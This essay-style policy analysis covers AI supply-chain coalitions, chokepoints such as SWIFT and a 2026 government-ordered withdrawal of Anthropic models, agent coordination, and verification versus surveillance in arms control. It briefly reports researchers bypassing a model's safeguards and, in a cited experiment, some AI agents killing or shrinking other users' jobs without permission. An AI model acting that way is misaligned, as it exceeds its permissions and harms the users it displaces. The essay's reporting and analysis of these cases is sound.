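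Pax Silica is a US-led coalition that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, described it as an economic security coalition based on the idea that security depends on a technological edge. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026 and the European Union in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August there were 25 signatories. When the Atlantic Council published *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, Taiwan and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, were partners but had not signed.

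The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a list of beliefs and intentions. The signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They set up no inspections, penalties, votes or dispute procedure, and they don't specify who decides which partners are trusted.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. It proposes five working groups. It also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations.

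The binding rules come from American law. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries where it saw a high risk that the chips would be diverted. One of the five was Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica that had just signed the new declaration. The department gave no country-by-country account of its evidence (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). The same rule covers remote use of chips in foreign data centres, a restriction aimed at China (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026).

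Membership therefore did not protect Singapore from controls that the leader set alone. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had raised a similar worry about India. The declaration attached no licensing requirements to the access it offered, but Bhandari thought Washington should assure India that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology India had already adopted.

The United States has also considered excluding countries that join rival initiatives. In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A month later Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell 35 governments they could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives with conflicting expectations. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of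 nothing." Reuters could not establish when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would change first. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that both sides want, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes this to its need for technology from both powers and its wish for a say in the rules.

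Pax Silica may soon have a monitoring tool. In August the State Department invited bids to build what Malay Mail (2026) calls a kind of digital passport for electronic components passing through the Panama Canal. The platform would certify each shipment's origin and route, and reliable shipments would clear customs faster. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to help assess each shipment's risk. National customs officers would keep the legal power to approve or reject cargo. The department sought up to $50 million, but by mid-November the outlet could not confirm a winning bidder or a start date.

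The platform's official purpose is faster trade, but Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that its real-time tracking could also help enforce export controls. A shipper wrongly rated as risky would face delays that its competitors avoided, and there are no rules yet for correcting such errors. If ports came to rely on the platform, its owner could use it as a chokepoint by cutting off their access.

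China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls the coalition an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. That describes American export controls fairly well but overstates what the declarations do. Pax Silica offers members some of the benefits of a club, including help with buying American AI products, but it isn't a defensive alliance because members haven't promised to defend one another. It is not yet a hegemonic bloc either, because a member can leave without breaking any obligation and Kazakhstan has so far stayed in both camps. Bean finds few tangible results and warns that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. But Bean also describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which each partner makes its own deals with Washington. That makes it harder for the partners to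 bargain together.

### The entente proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition that would seek military superiority through AI, which Pax Silica's members have not agreed to do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and feared that autocracies would use it for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which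 democracies kept the upper hand, but warned that it would be very difficult and would require great wisdom in balancing rewards against force.

This is close to Gruber's bloc on a world scale. The coalition goes ahead without its rivals, and they join because they can no longer carry on as before. Their consent would not show that they had gained. A supporter can reply that the status quo was disappearing anyway, and that the realistic alternative is an autocratic bloc with the same lead and fewer scruples.

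The physicist Max Tegmark criticized the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that the race could destroy the winners along with everyone else because nobody knows how to control the very powerful AI the coalition would be racing to build. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI has strong reason to sabotage the rival's projects. If they are right, the most dangerous period would come before the coalition had the superiority its offer depends on.

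Only the leader's own voters can remove the leader's government. People in a smaller member state, or in a country that joined late to get access to medicine, would therefore live under coalition rules made by officials they could not dismiss. On Pettit's account, they would be dominated even if those officials always behaved well.

Amodei has since kept the aim and added limits. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argued that strict chip controls could leave the United States and its allies alone in the lead, at least for a time, and that they might then make that lead durable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but not in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. Those limits would protect citizens from their own governments,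 but would not give a small ally any say over who gets the chips.

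## Owning the infrastructure that others coordinate through

A small ally with no say over who gets AI chips depends on those who decide. Companies and households could come to depend in a similar way on the systems through which their AI agents find partners, bargain and settle disputes. If users have no alternative to such a system, its owner can charge them for access, monitor their dealings and shut them out, even without being a better negotiator than they are.

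### Why users gather in one place

A hub is a service through which many parties deal with one another, such as a registry of AI agents. Buyers' agents search the registry that lists the most sellers, and sellers list where most buyers search, so each new user makes the largest registry more attractive. Economists call this a network effect. A hub also reduces the number of connections each party needs. Ten firms that deal with one another directly must each maintain nine links, but with a hub each needs only one.

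Leaving gets harder with time. A company may have named one arbitration service in hundreds of contracts, and the company's record of honest dealing may exist only on one platform. Lawyers can also predict the rulings of an arbitration service that has decided 100,000 disputes much better than those of a new one.

Tools that both parties use together will probably end up with fewer dominant providers than tools that advise only one party. A tenant can switch private advisers alone but needs the landlord's agreement to switch mediators, and the two will most easily agree on a service they both already trust.

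Competing platforms may also run on the same model, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* puts projected 2026 capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies at $600–700 billion. If three arbitration services use one developer's model, that developer can change the rulings of all three.

A dominant hub is still hard to create. *Network and Structural Power* (Drezner, 2026) lists international networks that failed, including the nineteenth-century Latin Monetary Union and the Soviet bloc's trade council. People who study only networks that survived will overestimate how easily such networks form.

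### What the owner can charge

Suppose a hub is worth 100 to a user, the best alternative is worth 70, and switching costs 10. A user who leaves ends up with 60. The user therefore stays as long as

100 − fee ≥ 70 − 10,

so the owner can charge up to 40. Someone who hasn't joined yet has no switching costs and will pay at most 30, which gives the owner a reason to charge newcomers little and raise the fee later. If each user could bargain with the owner, Nash's rule would split the 40 evenly and the fee would be 20. But the owner of a hub with a million users usually just posts its terms.

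The alternative may be worth only 70 because so few people use it. If everyone moved there together, it might be worth 95 to each of them, and the hub's owner could charge no more than 15. Users would have to organise that move, and the hub might be the easiest place to do it.

The owner can take its 40 in forms other than money, such as data or rules that favour its own products. Taking even the full 40 isn't domination if the user can live tolerably on 60. If the alternative were worth only 15, the owner could take 95. It would then dominate a user who needed most of that 95 to stay in business and had no way to contest the fee.

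Owners can also demand other concessions in return for access, but a high fee weakens this leverage. Suppose a user gets 100 from the infrastructure before the fee, and would get 60 without it. At a fee of 10, the user keeps 90 and would lose 30 by being shut out, so the user will give up anything worth less than 30 to stay. At a fee of 40, the user would be no worse off outside, so the owner can't win concessions by threatening exclusion.

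### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two ways a state can use a network hub it controls. The panopticon effect is leverage from seeing the information that passes through the network. The chokepoint effect is leverage from being able to cut others off from a network they need.

One of their main cases was SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to tell one another to move money. It has more than 11,500 member institutions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's American data centre and searched them for terrorist financing. The public learned of this from newspapers in 2006.

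SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when it disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT itself. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, which European governments still supported, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again under American pressure. France, Germany and Britain then built their own channel for trade with Iran, called INSTEX. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

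Russia's gas pipelines turned out to be a much weaker chokepoint. Drezner writes that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American, European and Russian policymakers all thought the pipelines gave Russia power over Europe. But Europe found other suppliers, at some economic cost, and Russia could not send the gas elsewhere without new pipelines that would take at least a decade to build.

A large market share is therefore not enough to create a chokepoint. Users must have no quick substitute, and the state that cuts them off must lose much less than they do. The state must also be able to exclude its target without excluding everyone else. Farrell and Newman stress that it needs legal authority over the hub and officials who know how to use it. The United States met all of these conditions with SWIFT, but Russia did not meet the first two with European gas.

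AI hubs could produce a stronger panopticon effect than SWIFT did. The owner of a negotiation platform might learn the worst terms each user would accept, which good negotiators try hardest to hide. The owner of an arbitration service would know who breaks promises, and the owner of a registry would know which firms are looking for a new supplier. RealPage got a narrow version of this view from the lease data it pooled.

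Rohozinski gives the example of a government that uses an American model to work out how badly American sanctions would hurt it. If officials in Washington could read its questions, they would know how much pressure to apply. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American firms even when the data is stored abroad.

*Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, that closed AI providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Mensch sells the alternative, so this is partly a sales pitch. But providers do keep some data, sometimes for good reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company required 30-day retention of customer data for its newest public model to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Records kept for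 security can also reveal details of a customer's business.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

That statement announced the clearest example so far of a chokepoint in AI. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to both versions to all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

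AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, it was also the first export control aimed at specific models instead of chips.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that if the safeguards failed, Mythos's hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos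 5 again, while other American organisations and international partners waited. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Users abroad lost access without warning. Alistair Carns, a British Member of Parliament, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). A Bengaluru developer who runs a community of more than 17,000 engineers, most of them outside the United States, wrote on Collabnix that nearly all of them had lost the model overnight. The order also covered citizens of Pax Silica's member states, despite the coalition's talk of access for trusted partners.

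The direct damage was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that the models were only days old, so most companies had not built anything important on them. Anthropic's other models kept working. Foreign users could not contest the order, but most could switch to another model with tolerable disruption, so the episode fell short of domination. A hospital that had spent two years building its scheduling system around one model would have been in a much worse position.

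Nadia Kadhim, who directs a European AI research organisation, objected that services could stop at the American government's whim, with no notice and no right of appeal. *Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the order had the same effect on foreign customers whether its motive was security or politics. Both points fit Pettit's account, in which an uncontrolled power to interfere dominates people even when its holder has good reasons.

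The order also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not single out foreigners. This made the chokepoint clumsy to use and gave American customers a reason to oppose the order. Forrester suggests that the episode could lead to citizenship checks on users, which might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. Such checks would shorten the next interruption for Americans but would also make it easier for the US government to cut off everyone else.

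Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reported that leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies a way around the US block. The scheme would restore their access but leave Washington in control of it. France also tried to reduce its dependence on American AI by speeding up its own AI plans and announcing a tool for civil servants based on Mistral's models, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026). On 18 June, Begeek's *Une crise politique qui ne freine pas la croissance d’Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales to businesses were still rising, although six days is too short a time to judge whether customers will leave.

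### Why AI may favour central ownership

Central control may also spread because it works better. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what changes when AI can gather and process that knowledge.

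Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. No contract can specify everything a manager might do to improve a café, so ownership affects how hard each party tries. A manager who owns the café keeps its earnings if talks with headquarters fail, and so gains more from improving it. But a headquarters that owns both cafés can run them together. In the simplest version of the model, central ownership creates more total value whenever

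λ > 1 + 3α.

λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters. If the manager could realise 20% alone, central ownership is sure to create more value once joint direction raises the value of effort by more than 60%. If the manager could realise nothing alone, any gain from joint direction is enough.

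Hayek's objection applies when only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes and the café is worthless without that knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to improve it, so the manager should own it. AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. A shopkeeper once knew best which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such patterns in its sales records. AI also lets one decision-maker handle more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

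Some forces favour local ownership. AI may never capture some knowledge, such as what a manager senses from a conversation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could also discourage investment in skills, since people have less reason to learn a trade if someone else will own the results. They add that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power.

Their condition compares total value and does not determine who gets it. In the model, the parties choose an owner together at the start, so a manager could demand payment for giving up the café. Users of a hub that grew through network effects never had that negotiation. After the handover, the manager has no café to fall back on, and headquarters may not need the manager once it has copied what the manager knows. Headquarters also has more power to punish, because it can cut a manager off from the whole network,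 while the manager can withhold only one café's contribution.

### One shared agent or many separate ones

Experiments with AI agents also show an advantage for central control. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group, a "coordinator", with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users competed for a shared resource. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients with urgent needs contacted a fully booked clinic, and their agents had to get them seen without abandoning the patients they displaced. In a third, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline.

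The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another. For the budget and the code queue, the score is the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, the score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
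|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

Separate agents failed partly because nobody took charge. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also killed or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a high total score can hide one user's agent overriding another's.

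A coordinator gets better results for the group because it knows everyone's needs and can decide for everyone, but this also lets its owner see all those needs and control all those decisions. The coordinators in the experiment had no owner with interests of its own. A real coordinator might favour its owner's friends. If the group still did better than it would have with separate agents, users would find this favouritism hard to notice.

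The fixes in the last column of the table make the dilemma less severe. In the code queue, telling separate Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priorities worked about as well as adding a team leader. In the clinic, the best fix was a set of three instructions, including a rule not to send urgent patients elsewhere. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues tried a leader that controlled all the jobs and one that only gave advice, and both did better than a team with no leader. For the group meals and trips, the researchers took runs that had failed with Opus 5 and added software that stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. With the software, 73% of those runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it.

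So these groups mostly needed shared priorities and a reliable procedure, which they could have without giving one owner all the control. Someone still has to set the priorities. The researchers did that here, and in most scenarios they also decided what counted as a good outcome. Users who disagree about whose job matters most would have to settle that first. The fixes also worked less well in the largest budget-sharing teams.

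### Ways out

The most direct way to escape the control of a model's owner is to use an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Users who run it privately also keep their questions private. Rohozinski notes that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, briefly led one ranking of such models in April 2026. Switzerland has released its own open model, and several Western firms published open models within a week in autumn 2026, according to *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026).

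These models are already good enough for some jobs. When Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities behind the June order, Kimi K2.7 could find them too. In the rent example, raising the alternative's value from 70 to 90 cuts the highest possible fee from 40 to 20. But the best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones, and that gap could matter a great deal to someone negotiating against a closed model. The United States also hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to an estimate Rohozinski cites. And downloading an open model doesn't give anyone a registry's users or an arbitrator's reputation.

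A new supplier may bring new dependencies. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Microsoft is putting billions of dollars into Mistral's European computing. Even Europe's leading alternative therefore relies partly on an American firm. Forrester advises companies to keep their software portable and test a replacement model before they need it, since a Chinese or European supplier answers to a government too.

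Interoperability would let agents on a small platform trade with agents on the largest one, so a user would give up little by moving to the small one. If users could also take their ratings and contracts with them, switching would get easier. With an alternative worth 95 and a switching cost of 2, the hub's owner could charge a fee of at most 7. However, more companies would then hold the users' records.

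Joint ownership can protect users from high fees, since they would be charging themselves, but it may not protect them from governments. SWIFT's members own it, yet the US Treasury still obtained its records and SWIFT still disconnected Iranian banks. Its members needed access to dollars, and part of SWIFT was subject to US law. A jointly owned AI hub would have the same weakness if it ran on one country's models or data centres.

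Leverage can also weaken with use. Drezner argues that American network power depends on other countries believing that Washington will rarely use it against them. Pressure on allies has won trade concessions but also led them to consider relying less on American networks. Washington's demands have also grown, as when it limited the 2012–2015 talks with Iran to the nuclear programme but made twelve demands in 2018, eight of them on other matters. By Drezner's account, the United States now coerces more often but doesn't succeed at a higher rate, and each country that resists shows others that they can too.

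But Drezner also finds that the United States still controls more of the world's networks than any other country, and the move away from the dollar remains slow and marginal. China's payment system, CIPS, has 194 direct participants, compared with SWIFT's 11,500 members. The gap is smaller than it looks, because many more banks use CIPS indirectly. Drezner thinks nobody can yet judge how far such rivals will get, because networks can grow slowly for years and then reach a tipping point.

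An owner needs less restraint when users take longer to leave. Suppose an owner can charge each user 10 a year indefinitely, or 40 a year until users build an alternative and leave. If the owner values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the lower fee is worth 100 in total. The higher fee is worth 76 if leaving takes two years, but 108 if it takes three. Europe replaced much of its Russian gas within a year, while China launched its own payment system, CIPS, in 2015 and still relies partly on SWIFT. A government near the end of its term has less reason for restraint, since its successor will bear most of the losses when users leave.

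## When verification becomes surveillance

The owner of a hub learns its users' secrets because their business passes through it. A party that accepts verification chooses to give an inspector access, to prove that it is keeping a promise, but the inspector may learn much more than that.

Verification is checking whether someone has kept a specific promise, while surveillance is gathering information about someone for whatever purposes the watcher chooses. They differ in five ways.

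| | Verification | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The watcher looks only at what bears on the promise | The watcher looks at anything of interest |
| Consent | The inspected party agreed to the method | The watched party refused or doesn't know |
| Reciprocity | Both sides accept similar checks | Only one side faces them |
| Retention | The watcher keeps data only as long as the check requires | The watcher keeps it indefinitely |
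| Use | The watcher uses the data only to judge compliance | The watcher also uses it to bargain, attack or prosecute |

Whether verification becomes surveillance depends mostly on what it covers and how its findings are used. An inspector who only counts nuclear material isn't spying, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, which may be unfair.

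Spy satellites are a hard case. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, they relied on satellites to check compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. The satellites photographed far more than launchers, and both governments kept the pictures and used them to plan for war. By the table, this was mostly surveillance. But the treaty added little exposure, since the satellites would have taken the same pictures without it. The test should therefore apply to the extra access an agreement provides. Verification becomes surveillance when the watcher uses that access for something other than checking the promise.

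Measures of how strict verification is can miss the risk that it becomes surveillance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament, scored 31 arms control agreements on six variables, including how deep inspectors' access goes and how independent they are. None of the six covers how long inspectors may keep their data or what else they may do with it.

### How much openness a deal needs

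In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a transparency-security trade-off keeps states arming when both sides could save money by agreeing to limits. Information that proves a state's compliance can also expose it to attack or pressure. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the trade-off gives it a reason to refuse.

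In one model of arms control, a state could arm secretly while another monitors it. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

The original model runs over many periods, but a simpler version with one choice for each state has the same logic. Suppose the inspected state gains G by arming undetected and loses L if the inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of detection, the state complies when pL is at least (1 − p)G, which means

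p ≥ G / (G + L).

Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth v to the monitoring state, and that exploiting what its inspectors learn would be worth a × p. It keeps the deal when

p ≤ v / a.

If G is 30 and L is 20, the chance of detection must be at least 60%. If v is 12 and a is 15, it can be at most 80%, so any chance between 60% and 80% works. But if the same inspections reveal twice as much militarily useful information, a rises to 30 and the maximum falls to 40%. No level of openness then satisfies both states, and they keep arming even though both would gain from a deal.

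If inspections revealed only whether states were complying, there would be no ceiling on them, and the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The trade-off is worse when weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to search more places. Other secrets in the same buildings also make it worse. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material requires inspectors to visit a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs might take them into many military bases.

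Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty was possible partly because American officials devised a factory-gate sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

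Iraq never found such a solution. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The service that had hidden these programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who investigated the service or searched the palaces would learn how to reach him, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. On captured tapes, senior Iraqi officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

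Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but their evidence doesn't show this. They argue that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied Washington, and point to the team that later established the weapons were gone. But that team worked after the invasion, when no Iraqi government was left to refuse it access. A 1998 American law had also declared support for removing Saddam, so Washington might have wanted him gone even with perfect proof that he had disarmed.

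### UNSCOM

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, as part of the truce that ended the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq agreed to this only because it had lost the war. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments. According to TIME, the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer. Inspectors signed a contract promising never to tell their own governments what they found.

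In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law defected and described how the security services kept material away from the inspectors. In response, UNSCOM staff began using radio scanners in February 1996 to listen in on the units that protected both Saddam and the hidden material, according to the Boston Globe article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). Scott Ritter, who led this work, said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety.

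Ritter also said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in the spring of 1998, automated it and gave UNSCOM none of the results. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head at the time, denied handing the eavesdropping over. American officials told TIME that they had spied only to help the inspectors, but conceded that their devices had recorded information that could help track Saddam's guards and choose bombing targets. One of them suggested that they couldn't be expected to ignore anything interesting the devices picked up.

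UNSCOM's leaders had approved the scanners, but the United States did not tell them all about a separate operation that used the commission's cameras, which watched more than 300 Iraqi sites. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and ordinary army units, which had little to do with banned weapons. The United States told neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, although the CIA did tell their American deputy. One official said Washington had not wanted to rely on a multinational body for its access.

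Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and American spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and should have noticed anything that didn't belong. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

The scanners began as something close to verification. Iraq hadn't agreed to them, but UNSCOM was using them to find banned weapons. They became surveillance once the United States kept the results for its own purposes. The antennas were surveillance from the start, because they collected information unrelated to UNSCOM's job, without its knowledge, under cover of equipment that Iraq had accepted.

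UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The bombs hit the headquarters of the service that guarded Saddam and the home of its head. It is unclear whether the intercepted conversations helped select these targets. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back in. The press published the spying stories in January and March 1999, too late to have caused the inspections to stop, but the stories made it harder to restart them. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel wanted even more intrusive monitoring, but with UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible.

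The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but the new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, four months before the invasion. For almost four years before they arrived, no UN team had been in Iraq to show that the weapons programmes had ended.

### AI as an inspector

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) extended the theory to cover how new technology changes the trade-off. The effect depends on three factors, and AI affects all of them.

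Unilateral monitoring is when one state observes another without its permission. AI should improve it, since intelligence agencies already collect far more satellite images than their analysts can examine. States could then agree to limits that they can check without sending inspectors.

Demonstrable control is the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove this to the other side. A fixed camera allows considerable control, because its owner can set its direction and resolution. A human inspector allows less, because the host can choose the route and confiscate the notes, but the inspector can still look around and remember. Vaynman thought AI would allow less control than either. The inspected state can't tell what a rival's system might infer from a harmless-looking picture, and the rival can't explain its system without revealing its own secrets. Even the people who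 train such systems don't fully understand how they reach their conclusions.

A state that gets better at hiding unrelated secrets can admit inspectors more safely, but if it gets better at hiding violations, the other side will want more access. AI can make fake satellite images, and analysts may not have the days needed to expose one. Vaynman expected states that cheat to benefit more than honest states with secrets to protect.

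Vaynman concluded that AI would make agreements without inspections easier, and agreements that use AI inside inspections less likely. Part of the argument is out of date because it relied on image classifiers that a few stickers could fool, and models are far more capable now. More capable models help unilateral monitoring, but they also give an inspected state more reason to fear what the inspector's software can infer.

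One advantage of software over human inspectors is that its owner can erase its memory. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, study sales talks in which AI agents for an inventor and an investor meet inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. If the talks fail, the system deletes whatever the inventor's agent disclosed. An AI arms inspector could delete what it had read in the same way, as the fishing companies' auditor does. However, everyone has to be sure that the environment is sealed, and an agent can't detect this directly, so it depends on evidence that someone gives it.

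### What innocent data can reveal

An inspector can reveal a lot even if it reports very little. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. A series of reports stating only whether a country complied could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use could reveal how reliable the country's data centres are. A rival could learn more by combining these reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The inspected country must also consider what better AI might later extract from stored data. Encryption protects that data only until someone breaks it, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

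Suppose inspectors can ask only whether a training run was larger than some amount, with a yes-or-no answer. If they can choose a new amount each time, they can halve the range of possible sizes with every answer. After ten answers, they know the size to within about a thousandth of the original range. A treaty that fixed the amount in advance and allowed one question per run would prevent this.

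Daley argues that these fears are self-reinforcing. A country that worries about spying restricts its data. The other side then becomes less certain that the first country is complying, and opponents of the deal there demand more access, which worries the first country more. Better analysis can speed up this cycle because it finds more violations and secrets in the same data. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

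No AI agreement has yet tested this argument. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that negotiators can break the cycle. The Americans found a less revealing way to inspect, and Soviet leaders decided that much of what their military wanted to hide was only waste and incompetence.

Daley's main proposal is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system has to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The inspected party must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured how much information leaked in six narrow verification tasks and reduced it. He says success on such tasks doesn't establish that a whole treaty system would withstand a hostile state. A filter also can't stop a government from combining the answers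 it receives with what its spies have learned elsewhere.

### Tracking AI chips

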